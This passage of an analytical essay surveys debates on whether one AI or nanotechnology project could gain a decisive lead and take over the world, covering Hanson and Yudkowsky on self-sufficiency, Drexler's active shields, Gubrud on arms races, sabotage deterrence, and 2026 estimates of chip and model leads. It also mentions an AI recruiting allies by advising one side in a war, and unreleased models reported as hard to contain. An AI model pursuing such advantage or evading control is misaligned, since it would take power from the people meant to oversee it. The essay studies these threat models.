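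*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts that followed. Yudkowsky agreed about Engelbart and explained the failure with a calculation. If a group produces 1 percent of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, making its own work 50 percent more productive speeds up its total progress by only 0.5 percent. After a year, it would be less than two days ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The same gain would put a group that produced half of its own progress three months ahead, and one that produced all of it six months ahead.

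Yudkowsky argued that a nanofactory could produce a very large share of what it uses. A software company buys its chips from a firm like Intel and its power from a utility, and it can't make either better or cheaper. A nanofactory builds from atoms, which Yudkowsky compared to "an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts", and it can make solar cells for energy. Its owners can therefore improve every stage of production, and more of the gain from each improvement goes into making the next one.

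Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with two thought experiments. In the first, someone sends a modern computer back to 1950, loaded with software but with no record of later science or history. He guessed that whoever received it, even the Soviet Union, could not use it to take over the world, because computing relies on a supply chain of chip factories. In the second, someone sends back a nanofactory with a library of designs for things like fusion generators and surveillance bacteria. He thought its owner might well be able to take over the world, and that a lack of factories would not be the obstacle.

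The comparison isn't quite fair, since the nanofactory comes with a library of advanced designs and the computer doesn't. In 1950, a computer that carried complete plans for a chip factory would be worth much more than one without them. But its owner would still need years to build the factory, and other countries could react in that time.

Yudkowsky concluded from this that, in general, the more of its own inputs a technology produces, the less stable a race to develop it becomes. His defence minister with five minutes to respond to a new battery was one example. In another, uploads run at ten thousand times human speed and nanofactories can rebuild any hardware at once. If one team makes its uploads 50 percent faster and stays fifty minutes ahead, the uploads gain an extra half-year of thinking, which they can use to find more improvements. He accepted that such a world might still be stable,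 but thought it would need stabilizing forces that today's world does not need.

### Hanson's replies

Hanson asked whether "full-scale nanotech" meant that one group could make everything on site, automatically, with little loss of efficiency. Yudkowsky replied that how much the group could produce mattered less than Hanson supposed, because a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity might be enough to run a research team of uploads. This helps his argument if the group already has the nanocomputers, but it doesn't explain how the group could have made them alone.

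Hanson then argued that even if machines did all the work, different groups could each automate one stage of production and ship parts to one another. He saw no general law that production becomes more local. In processing bulk materials, a plant's capacity grows roughly with its volume and its cost with its surface area, so a plant with eight times the capacity costs about four times as much, which halves the cost per unit. Small plants have other advantages, such as faster delivery and more variety, so the best size can change in either direction.

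Yudkowsky pointed out that the typical computer of 2008 did its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialized machines, even though sending data costs almost nothing. He admitted that this proved nothing about factories. Hanson observed a few days later that computing was becoming less local. He had the better of the exchange, because that trend has continued. The most demanding computing of 2026 takes place in enormous data centres full of specialized chips, usually far from the people who use the results.

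Yet the two men agreed about a good deal. Hanson, in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* (2007), laid out a series of possible futures, each of which adds an assumption to the one before:

1. Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them.
2. General-purpose plants replace most specialized ones.
3. Small plants in or near homes do most of the manufacturing.
4. The plants become so cheap that they usually sit idle, like home computers.
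5. A plant can copy itself in much less than a year.

Hanson thought the fifth could give the first commercial or military power to achieve it a "large and sudden, and hence destabilizing, cost advantage". That is close to Drexler's claim, although Hanson considered it the least likely of the five.

The size of the advantage would depend on costs just before the breakthrough. Suppose a product costs $100 to make, including $20 for materials and energy that even a self-copying plant must obtain. A group that goes straight from ordinary factories to self-copying ones cuts its cost from $100 to $20. If cheap general-purpose plants had already lowered the cost to $25, self-copying plants would save only another $5. The suddenness of the advantage would depend on the copying time, the length of the lead and the stock of product designs, which are also the main elements of Drexler's first three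 steps.

### Whether AIs would share what they learn

For AI, the main disagreement was over whether one project's improvements would spread to the others. In posts exchanged with Hanson in December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that they mostly would not. Researchers at the time shared raw data but almost nothing that their programs had learned from it. Every serious project had its own architecture, so two AIs that had both seen an apple would represent what they learned differently. An AI that discovered how to improve itself would therefore keep the benefit. Yudkowsky took Hanson to be predicting that many specialized AIs would trade skills and improve together, which he did not expect.

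Hanson replied that academic "visionaries" were a poor guide to commercial developers, who have good reasons to adopt common standards. He also thought that a capable system needs a huge amount of accumulated content, which matters much more than its basic architecture. Twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it a million times more effective, but he thought even that would be nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world. He saw no sign that such insights were coming in quick succession. He called locality "the real sticking point".

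He made one large concession, about uploads. He accepted that if a single group made the last breakthrough in modelling brain cells when computers cost far less than human wages, it could gain enormous wealth to use as it liked. That situation is a hardware overhang, and it would give the group a sudden lead even if it was not self-sufficient.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted very well how AI would develop. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, yet modern language models are made in roughly that way. But he also insisted that an AI would need to inherit much of humanity's accumulated content, and these models are trained on a large part of everything people have written. Yudkowsky was right that leading developers would each train their own systems, but he did not foresee distillation, in which one company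 trains its model on the outputs of another's. Distillation works between different architectures because both models can read and write ordinary language.

### What AI companies still have to buy

Today's leading AI companies depend on the rest of the world economy most visibly for chips. *Dreams of Autarky* predicts that a group that has to make its own will fall behind. China is now testing that prediction because American export controls restrict its access to the best foreign chips and chipmaking equipment. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as its American competitor Nvidia, and they think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

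Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated how much electricity the computers at a site in Inner Mongolia could use. They measured and counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and calculated how much heat those units could remove. Four buildings there could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. The three already operating hold about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the combined computing power of roughly 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90 percent confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). The site is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

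China has plenty of energy, so energy is not the main problem there. A newer Nvidia chip does about 2.5 times the work of an H100, while Huawei's main chip at the site does about three-quarters as much work as an H100. Electricity is therefore a poor substitute for access to the world's best chip industry. This strongly supports Hanson, because China is an enormous economy and he was writing about small groups.

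Chips also matter for research. By Tadepalli's formula for software progress, a company with the same labour as its rival but a twenty-fifth of the computing power would progress about a quarter as fast, and would need 14 times the labour to keep up. Tadepalli concludes that the computing power used for experiments is a promising target for government regulation, which it could not be if AI companies made their own chips.

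Customers provide much of the money. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and has grown at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Todd notes that higher revenue pays for more computing, which keeps the growth going. But the supply of chips limits how much computing a company can buy. If a company had a tenth of the world's AI computing and expanded it eightfold a year, while the world's total grew about 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, it would own all the world's AI computing within two years. After that, it could grow only as fast as chip production allowed.

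### What they now make for themselves

AI companies are much less dependent on outsiders for research labour. They used to get nearly all of it by hiring people, but their own models now provide a growing share. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research as much as its models have, however many people it hired. In Yudkowsky's terms, the company has brought part of its supply chain inside.

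His calculation about Engelbart gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Ho and colleagues estimate that slightly more than half of recent progress in AI comes from better software. Some of that comes from published research and from copying rivals rather than from a company's own work. If a company produced half of its total progress itself, a 50 percent improvement in its own work would speed up the total by 25 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for Engelbart. AI companies are thus far from self-sufficient, though much closer to it than Engelbart was.

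A local takeoff might not require complete independence. When Hanson reposted parts of his essay on Overcoming Bias in 2008, a reader commented that they were less worried about isolated groups than about companies like Google, which take what they need from the rest of the world but keep many of their improvements private. Such a company has the benefits of trade that Hanson described and can still pull ahead. AI companies fit this description. They buy the same chips as their rivals and train on much the same public text, but they guard their methods, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

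This strategy has two limits. Suppliers also gain from a customer's success, as Hanson noted in 2008, and they can use that gain to serve the customer's rivals. They can also stop selling, or a government can make them stop. According to Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), Chinese AI companies stayed close to the American leaders for two years with the help of smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models. In November 2026 the American government and AI companies moved to block all three.

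### Evidence that would favour each side

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about things that people can observe, at least in part:

| What to watch | Favours Hanson | Favours Yudkowsky | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's advantage over the next company | Stays at a few months | Grows with each generation of models | A few months |
| Progress at a company that gets no new chips | Slows soon | Keeps speeding up | No leading company has tried it |
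| Customers | The leader must sell its best models to pay for chips | The leader can keep them private and still grow | Revenue pays for much of the computing |
| New methods | Rivals soon have them too | They stay in one company | Companies guard them, but rivals can learn from a model's outputs |
| Chips and power | Outside firms provide them | The leader's own AI and robots make them | Mostly outside firms |

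The first row is the easiest to measure and to misread. METR found a bigger speed-up at Anthropic than among all developers together. This could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but the difference may come from flaws in the benchmark scores.

The second row would be the most informative, because it tests whether software can keep improving itself on a fixed stock of machines. The Chinese companies are the closest available test, although they still get some new chips. Parekh estimates that the American lead was three to six months before the new restrictions and is nine months now. If the lead grows to several years, outside chips and rivals' outputs matter about as much as Hanson would expect. If the Chinese companies stay within a year of the leaders with a small fraction of the hardware, better software can make up for much of what a group cannot buy.

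## From a short lead to military supremacy

A nine-month lead is useful to companies that sell AI, but Drexler expected much shorter leads to matter in war. In chapter 12 of *Engines of Creation*, he wrote that with fast replicators or advanced AI, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". He was explaining why the democracies and the Soviet bloc could not rely on a balance of power. He thought developing the technology jointly would not be enough either. He compared the two sides to gunmen facing each other with weapons drawn. Their power is equal, but the one who shoots first removes the threat from the other.

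A day could be enough to build an arsenal. Replicators that double in number every fifteen minutes would run out of materials well before the day ended. If the leader also had engineering machines a million times faster than people, each could do about 2,700 years of round-the-clock human work in a day. But the leader would also have to find out that it was ahead, decide to attack, and disable every weapon the other side could use in reply. Drexler did not work out how the leader would do this to an enemy with thousands of nuclear warheads. He rejected suppressing foreign research by force partly because it would mean conquering nuclear powers, which he called "hardly a safe policy".

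### Why Gubrud expected no winner

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud accepted that a nation with a big enough lead could disarm any rival, even one with nuclear weapons, perhaps with few casualties. It might send insect-sized devices to disable the enemy's weapons at a chosen moment, and build almost any number of interceptors to shoot down the rest. Assemblers could dig deep shelters for the whole population within days. Tiny sensors throughout the ocean would find any submarine.

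But he did not think any nation would get that far ahead. Universities and companies all over the world were doing the early research. He expected governments to start racing once assemblers looked about five years away, with the United States, Japan and Europe in front and countries such as Russia, China, India and Israel joining in. Getting there early would be very expensive, and falling costs would help the followers. If the cost of developing the first assembler halved every year, a country that could spend $64 billion would be only three years ahead of one that could spend $8 billion.

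Gubrud also expected nuclear weapons to deter attacks until nanotechnology was very refined. He doubted that politicians would risk attacking a large nuclear arsenal. He thought the leaders of a democracy would probably refuse to start an unprovoked war with a large country, even if it had no nuclear weapons left. Meanwhile, the countries that were behind could build more warheads. He estimated that any of the larger nuclear powers could have tens of thousands within about ten years, using ordinary technology.

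A nearly perfect attack might still fail. Suppose a rival has 1,000 warheads, a surprise attack disables 99 percent of them, and interceptors stop 90 percent of the rest. On average one warhead gets through, and the chance that none does is only 37 percent.

### Races that reward the first shot

Gubrud thought several states would most likely get advanced nanotechnology at about the same time. He used two ideas from Cold War strategy to explain why this did not reassure him.

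An arms race is more or less stable depending on how much a country gains from extra effort. If a rival can match any increase, and being slightly behind hardly affects the balance of power, nobody has much reason to rush. Replicators make an arms race unstable because they double in number each generation, so every generation of delay leaves a country's replicators outnumbered by another factor of two.

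Crisis stability depends on whether a side gains by striking first. During the Cold War, missile submarines helped keep crises stable because an attacker could not find them all. Gubrud expected that, with replicators, opposing sides' machines would mingle throughout the oceans and in orbit. As their numbers grew, the machines would be closer together, and a victim would have less time to respond to an attack on all its machines at once.

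Suppose each side has 1,000 machines in the same stretch of sea, and a surprise attack destroys 90 percent of the victim's. If the machines carry nuclear warheads, the victim's remaining 100 can still destroy the attacker's cities, so the attacker gains little. If the machines can fight only each other, the attacker now has ten times as many as the victim.

Gubrud called the fear that a rival might gain a decisive lead "ultimately the most compelling reason to expect a nanotechnic arms race". The danger therefore exists even if no one could win. A weaker country might arm in secret and then attack before it lost its head start, or a superpower might attack a challenger that was growing quickly. He thought AI could create the same situation without assemblers, by removing the limit that the number of available people had placed on military production in the Cold War.

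In January 1999 Yudkowsky, then 19, called Gubrud's paper the "only halfway sane analysis" he had seen. He was more pessimistic than Gubrud about deterrence. He wrote that mutual assured destruction "won't work" against nanotechnology, which gives less warning than nuclear weapons and allows a more effective first strike. He also wrote that threatened nuclear powers might attack first.

### The smallest group that could take over

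That September, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed on the Extropians' list how big a group would have to be to take over the world. Hanson pointed out that people have feared military coups since ancient times and watch for them, so a small group has little chance of seizing the world that way. A sudden technical advance might catch everyone unprepared, but most people who worried about this had a small laboratory in mind, and he found that hard to take seriously.

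Yudkowsky largely agreed. He thought a sudden takeover would need at least a small country or a very large laboratory, such as a major corporation's, and more likely a large country. A small laboratory could do it only if AI was already doing part of the design work when the assembler breakthrough came. Otherwise, a breakthrough in a small laboratory would be a serious problem because more than one large power might get hold of it.

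Hanson accepted the point about size, but the two disagreed about what crude nanotechnology could do. Yudkowsky thought it was enough to conquer most countries if it could get past the security around nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and set off small explosions in exactly the right places. Hanson replied that this "vastly underestimates the difficulty", and compared the plan to the cartoon *Pinky and the Brain*, in which two mice fail to take over the world in every episode. Hanson's doubt seems reasonable, because an attacker would need to know where everything was and would still have to govern afterwards. A group that only wanted to put a rival out of a race would need to do much less.

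Yudkowsky's exception for AI matters more now than it did in 1999, because AI already does part of the engineering at the leading companies. These companies are larger than small laboratories but far smaller than countries.

### A week ahead, or fifty minutes

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky considered much shorter leads. In one example, a hundred groups are working on self-replicating nanotechnology and one succeeds a week before the others. A week seems long enough to be decisive, since Freitas had calculated that some replicators could spread through the whole Earth in two days.

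One would expect a lead of about a week in such a crowded race. If a hundred groups finish at random times over two years, the average gap between the first and the second is just over seven days. With ten groups, it is more than nine weeks.

The example assumes that the winner gets full self-replication all at once and already has working weapon designs, and Yudkowsky doubted both. He also noted that other countries would still have nuclear missiles, which would deter an attack with crude nanotechnology. This position is closer to Gubrud's than to the one Yudkowsky held in 1999.

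His other example starts in a world that already has mature nanotechnology. One country is a day ahead in making uploads that are healthy enough to do research, and they run at ten thousand times human speed, so fifty minutes is nearly a year to them. They work on making themselves faster:

| Part of the day | Speed compared with a person | Years of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | 10,000 times | 1.1 |
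| Second hour | 100,000 times | 11 |
| The other 22 hours | 1,000,000 times | About 2,500 |

This requires the uploads to become ten times faster in each of the first two hours, and nanofactories to rebuild their computers almost immediately. It also requires that the research not depend on slow experiments and that the leader not share its results. If new computers took a week to build, the day would provide 27 years of thinking instead of 2,500.

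Yudkowsky did not expect this future, since he thought somebody would use such powerful computers to create a dangerous AI first.

Even if it happened, the uploads would have to turn their ideas into defences before their lead could protect anyone. A missile can fly from Moscow to New York in 24 minutes, so a rival fifty minutes behind would have time to launch one and hit its target.

### Four years with the only atomic bomb

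The United States once had a much longer lead in atomic weapons. It tested a bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that during those 49 months the United States may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage. It could have built up its arsenal and then threatened, or carried out, attacks on any Soviet nuclear programme. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who argued for this, but the government did not do it.

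The United States might not have been able to turn its nuclear monopoly into military supremacy. It had about nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948. A commenter on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, argued that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union and might have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. The Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. A reader of the 2008 debate asked whether Panama could have conquered the world if it had been the only country with the bomb. Much of the American advantage came from the bombers, bases and industry behind the weapon.

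The leader also didn't know how long its lead would last. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, and a government that expects four more years of safety has little reason to do something terrible now.

The case is therefore evidence against Drexler's assumption that the leader would act before others caught up. It is weaker evidence about whether a leader with assemblers could succeed, because replicators would supply the numbers the Americans lacked. Bostrom adds that a nuclear war of conquest would have done almost unthinkable harm. A leader that could disarm everyone without killing anyone would find conquest much more tempting.

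Gubrud drew his warning from the years after the monopoly. Throughout the 1950s, American forces stayed ready to launch a massive first strike, even after the Soviet Union had a credible deterrent. Long-range missiles then cut the warning time to minutes, and in 1962 the two countries came close to nuclear war over Cuba. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

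### Takeoff speed and lead time

Bostrom compared the length of a typical technological lead with the length of an AI takeoff. He looked at six technologies that both superpowers considered important. The second country was 49 months behind with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb and 60 with missiles with several independently aimed warheads. For satellites, human spaceflight and intercontinental missiles, the gap was between one and four months.

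If AI goes from human level to superintelligence in hours or days, even the shortest of these leads is long enough for one project to finish the transition before the next begins. If it takes decades, several projects will almost certainly make the transition at the same time. If it takes months or years, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

He gave an example in which two projects overlap and the leader still wins. The takeoff lasts a year. For the first nine months people do most of the work of improving the AI, and for the last three the AI does most of it. The second project starts six months after the first. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, while its rival won't reach the fast final stage until month 15. By the same arithmetic, any lead of more than three months would let the leader finish before its rival's final stage began.

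Christiano gave the opposing view in a guest contribution to the reading guide. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage is enormous. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. By the same estimate, a company spending $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase, so the growth of AI companies has weakened this argument.

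A reader objected that a project wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could defeat the world's armies. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war, which also needs a lot of equipment and personnel. He thought it more likely that a government would seize a dominant company's assets than that the company would defeat the government.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that one project could win even if progress was gradual. Supporters of this view often cite the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, each by a few hundred Spaniards. Critics reply that disease and large numbers of local allies helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo answered, in the comments on the reading guide, that an AI could also find allies by advising one side in a human war.

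*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, models how a lead might grow over a longer period. It follows the gaps between two economies in AI quality, in how widely they use AI, and in hardware. Wider use produces experience that improves AI and profits that pay for more hardware, which can widen the gaps, while imitation narrows them. For example, if these effects widened a gap by 30 percent a year and imitation closed 20 percent a year, the gap would double in about seven years.

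In Sytsma's model, an early lead can either fade or grow into lasting dominance, even without an intelligence explosion. Followers do much better if they respond while the gap is small. But the model assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that its owners can deploy it reliably. It also concerns economic power, which a state would still have to turn into military power.

### What the lead would have to overcome

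*The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), argues that superintelligence would bring decades of military progress very quickly. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in about 100 hours of ground fighting.

Gubrud had rejected the same war as a guide to fighting an equal. He described Iraq's technology as only a generation behind, but Iraq was also outnumbered and had no allies, no nuclear weapons and little industry of its own. A nine-month lead would produce a 25-year advantage only if military research ran at 33 times its normal speed. The leader would then have to manufacture the new weapons and train people or machines to use them.

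Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A cyberweapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure might let its owner dominate opponents without affecting their nuclear deterrents. A "strategic monopoly" would require neutralizing those deterrents too, perhaps by making submarines visible, finding every mobile launcher, or building an impenetrable missile defence.

Some analysts doubt that this is possible. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that an attacker would have to reduce the expected retaliation to a level it could bear, which would require many difficult technical conditions to hold at once. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. They also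 mention the argument that spies could make any lead short-lived, because a country that stole a finished AI model would catch up without repeating the research.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a simple formula for when a nuclear first strike is worth the risk. If π is the chance that the strike succeeds, *D* the damage if it fails and *I* a fixed cost, then the prize *V* must satisfy

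*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

Ignoring the fixed cost, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of success needs a prize worth at least a ninth of the damage. At 99 percent, the prize only has to be worth a ninety-ninth of the damage. So if AI made disarming strikes more reliable, deterrence would weaken well before they were certain to work.

The paper concludes that fear of disaster deters nobody from racing to build human-level AI. But it assumes that the winner completely dominates the loser and that the loser cannot retaliate, which Fearon disputes. A loser whose submarines still worked could retaliate.

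### Whether rivals would wait

All of this assumes that the other side does nothing until the leader is ready, but Drexler did not expect that. He thought a secret programme to build assemblers would involve too many people for too many years to stay hidden, and that the Soviet Union might attack "while they still could".

Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence on this danger and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to gain a monopoly with advanced AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might start with spying, then secretly corrupt the training process, launch cyberattacks on power and cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Building a data centre deep underground to protect it would take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it in the meantime. Knowing this, no state would try to gain a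 monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already in this situation.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers it a possible default, and points out that countries have often sabotaged each other's military technology.

Nuclear retaliation still works after an attack has begun. Sabotage has to come before the front-runner succeeds, so its timing matters much more. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses the timing for a related case, in which two countries pause AI development and the one that is behind secretly continues. The leader stays ahead if it restarts before the other catches up. If it takes a time *D* to detect the cheating and a time *ℓ* to respond, and the follower needs a time *T* to catch up, the condition is

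*D* + *ℓ* < *T*

If the leader paused with a nine-month lead and the follower advanced at the leader's old pace, the leader would still be three months ahead after taking four months to detect the cheating and two to restart. If the follower advanced twice as fast, it would catch up after four and a half months, before the leader had restarted.

The same inequality applies to sabotage if *T* is the time the front-runner needs to become too strong to stop. Sabotage could work against a takeoff that lasts a year, but not against one that lasts a week if spies need a month to notice it. A state that fears a very fast takeoff therefore has a reason to attack early, on suspicion alone, which is the kind of crisis Gubrud feared.

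Researchers disagree widely about how likely such attacks are. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at one extreme and Burdette and colleagues at the other. A rival might doubt that supremacy is possible, that the United States is on course to achieve it, or that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gave each of these a one-in-two chance, assuming the earlier ones held, it would put the chance of all three at one in eight. That might or might not be enough to make it risk a nuclear war.

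Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could also make states quick to attack in a crisis. AI adds to that danger because inspectors cannot count it the way they count missiles, so both sides might think they would win.

Deterrence also requires each side to know what the other would do. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on which actions would provoke which responses. The United States has made little progress on this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a national strategy for deterring attacks on American AI a significant gap.

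### How long the leads are in 2026

Parekh estimates that the United States leads China by nine months. In Bostrom's example of a one-year takeoff, that would be more than enough for a decisive advantage, and the few months between the leading American companies might be just enough. If the takeoff lasted ten years, neither lead would guarantee such an advantage.

Such estimates rely mainly on models that people outside the companies can test, and the companies have better ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described internal debates over whether the newest models could ever be released safely. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of the unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open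 for more than 150 years.

Mills gives no figure in months for the gap between internal and public models. If every company holds its models back for the same length of time, the public gap between two companies is the real one. But if the leader waits six months and its rival releases its models immediately, a public lead of three months is really nine. Rivals also can't copy a model by training on its outputs if they can't use it. Some employees want the companies to keep all future frontier models internal, which would make leads harder to measure from outside and probably longer.

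A bigger private lead does not necessarily mean a bigger military lead. The people who spoke to Mills said the strongest models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. A company could therefore be well ahead of its rivals and still have nothing an army could safely use.

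## What the leader does with the lead: from the leading force to the singleton

In chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler predicted that a leader with an advantage large enough to use would probably let no opponent catch up. His advice to the democracies, in chapter 12, is much gentler. He reached it by finding a fault in each of the other ways people might handle assemblers and advanced AI.

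### The strategies Drexler ruled out

| Strategy | Drexler's objection |
|---|---|
| Researchers refuse to do dangerous work | Other researchers will do it |
| A city, country or alliance bans the research | A more repressive state becomes the leading force |
| All countries sign a ban | Nobody can say where to draw the line or check that others respect it |
| One power suppresses research everywhere by force | It would have to conquer nuclear powers, and then nobody could restrain it |
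| The democracies run an all-out secret programme | The Soviet Union would find out and might attack first |
| Rivals keep a balance of power | A lag of one day could be fatal |
| Rivals develop the technology together | Both get weapons and neither gets a defence |

Drexler saw some sense in giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally and relying on popular resistance. But he thought resistance, even by a "nation of Gandhis", would fail against a state with assemblers and AI. Giving up the research would therefore mean disarming without a workable defense.

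He thought suppression by force would fail even if the conquest succeeded. The conqueror would be a major technological power that had just shown its willingness to use force, and it would have to stop its own researchers as well as everyone else's. It would also have to watch the whole world indefinitely. If the chance of a lapse were 1 percent each year, the chance of getting through a century without one would be only 37 percent. When a lapse came, no defences would be ready, because nobody would have been free to work on them openly.

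Drexler viewed joint development more favorably than the other options. He argued that arms control has each side trying to hinder the other, while cooperation gives both a common task and a shared language of mathematics and diagrams. The two superpowers had already flown a joint space mission in the 1970s. He also pointed out that a verifiable ban would require each side's experts to be constantly inside the other's laboratories, which is about as close as working together. But cooperation alone would leave the two sides equally armed and each with a reason to strike first, like the gunmen in his analogy.

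Most of these objections depend on assemblers multiplying quickly and in secret. If assemblers took months to double and needed a large, visible industry, a one-day lag would not be fatal, and inspectors would have facilities to inspect. Drexler's case against a treaty and against a balance of power is therefore only as strong as the earlier steps of his argument. His objection to local bans is stronger because it depends only on someone else wanting the technology.

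### Active shields

Drexler's plan combined parts of the strategies he had rejected. He wanted the democracies to keep a lead "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", because people who think they are losing a race may panic. They should avoid threatening any government's control over its territory, make their institutions as open as the work allows, and offer the Soviet Union a role. They should use the time they gained to build what he called active shields.

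An active shield is an automated defence designed to protect people without threatening anyone. A nanotechnological shield would consist of tiny machines that hunt dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Drexler wanted to develop these shields through contests in which engineers, hobbyists, hackers and automated design systems would invent attacks and defences inside sealed laboratories. The best shields would then go on to trials in Earthlike environments in space.

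His evidence that defence could win came mostly from biology. Living things have been fighting off molecular invaders for more than a billion years. Defenders also have prepared positions, local knowledge and stockpiles, and these advantages don't depend on the technology. He added that if a leader's engineering machines worked a million times faster than people, they could put a million years of design into its shields in one year. This is reasonable evidence that a shield could exist, but an immune system needs to save only enough individuals for the species to continue. A shield against replicators that can multiply without limit may not be able to tolerate many failures.

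Drexler illustrated the policy with missile defence, an example that did not need assemblers. He imagined a system in space that fires only at massive flights of missiles and cannot tell which side launched them. To an attacker it would be like a mountain range, an obstacle that belongs to nobody. Other countries could inspect the design to see what the system would and wouldn't do, without learning enough to copy the technology.

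A shield like that would still favour the leader. If it stopped every missile, both sides would lose their nuclear deterrents, but only the leader would have assemblers. The Soviet Union would therefore have had good reason to fear the system, even if it treated both sides' missiles alike.

The nanotechnological shield has a related problem. Drexler was confident in it partly because he assumed that the leader would already have stopped its rivals. The shield would then face only what somebody could build in secret inside the protected territory, not "the resources of half a continent". But the leader would have to keep other states from arming until the shield was ready, and it is hard to see how it could do that while leaving their territory alone. The peaceful plan in chapter 12 thus partly depends on the prediction in chapter 11.

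### Burning the bridge

Chapter 11 also describes ways to gain time without conquering anyone. The leader could hand out sealed assembler laboratories, thumb-sized devices that would let outsiders experiment but destroy their contents if anyone broke in. It could also distribute limited assemblers, which could make only certain products. Most people would then have little reason to develop assemblers of their own.

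The leader could also make its route hard to follow. If the first crude machines were made of designed proteins, as Drexler expected, they would be obsolete as soon as they had built something better. The leader could then destroy the records of the protein designs without slowing its progress. It could even organize the work from the start so that nobody knew more than a small part of the system.

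Drexler called these measures "no more than delaying tactics", and the delay might be short. Destroying records hinders a group that hopes to copy the leader, but not one that is three months behind on its own route. Gubrud expected several such groups. Rivals would also know that an assembler was possible and could read Drexler's published outline of how to start. The tactic helps most when the leader is already far ahead and least needs the help. It also fits badly with the advice in chapter 12 to be as open as possible, since a rival that sees the leader destroying its records will wonder what else it is hiding.

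### How near this comes to a singleton

A leading force that let no opponent catch up would be largely safe from threats to its supremacy, which is half of what Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires. Bostrom, citing *Engines of Creation*, writes that a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could plausibly produce a singleton, because the leader could use its superiority to stop others from catching up.

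Drexler did not want the leader also to control such things as taxes and the allocation of territory. He expected the leader to hold a greater concentration of power than any in history, and he wanted checks and balances on it, with its purposes and methods open to public scrutiny. He thought only policing "on a totalitarian scale" could permanently stop independent development, and that such policing would be about as dangerous as the replicators. In chapter 13 he warned that totalitarian states whose technology needed neither workers nor soldiers might get rid of most of their people.

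But his shield would still give somebody a good deal of control. If it destroyed dangerous replicators wherever they appeared, whoever wrote its rules would decide what machines people in every country could build. That is much less power than setting taxes or borders, but it would stay limited only if the operators chose to keep it so or other institutions could make them.

Drexler was optimistic because democratic governments could already "blast continents" and imprison their citizens, yet stayed fairly tame. But those governments needed millions of soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, and Drexler himself expected the technology to end much of that dependence.

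### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom was using the word "singleton" by September 1998. In a reply to Yudkowsky on the Extropians' list that month, he defined it as "a power which does not face any external competition", limited only by the laws of nature and standards it set for itself. His "singleton thesis" was that a permanent singleton would form in the not too distant future.

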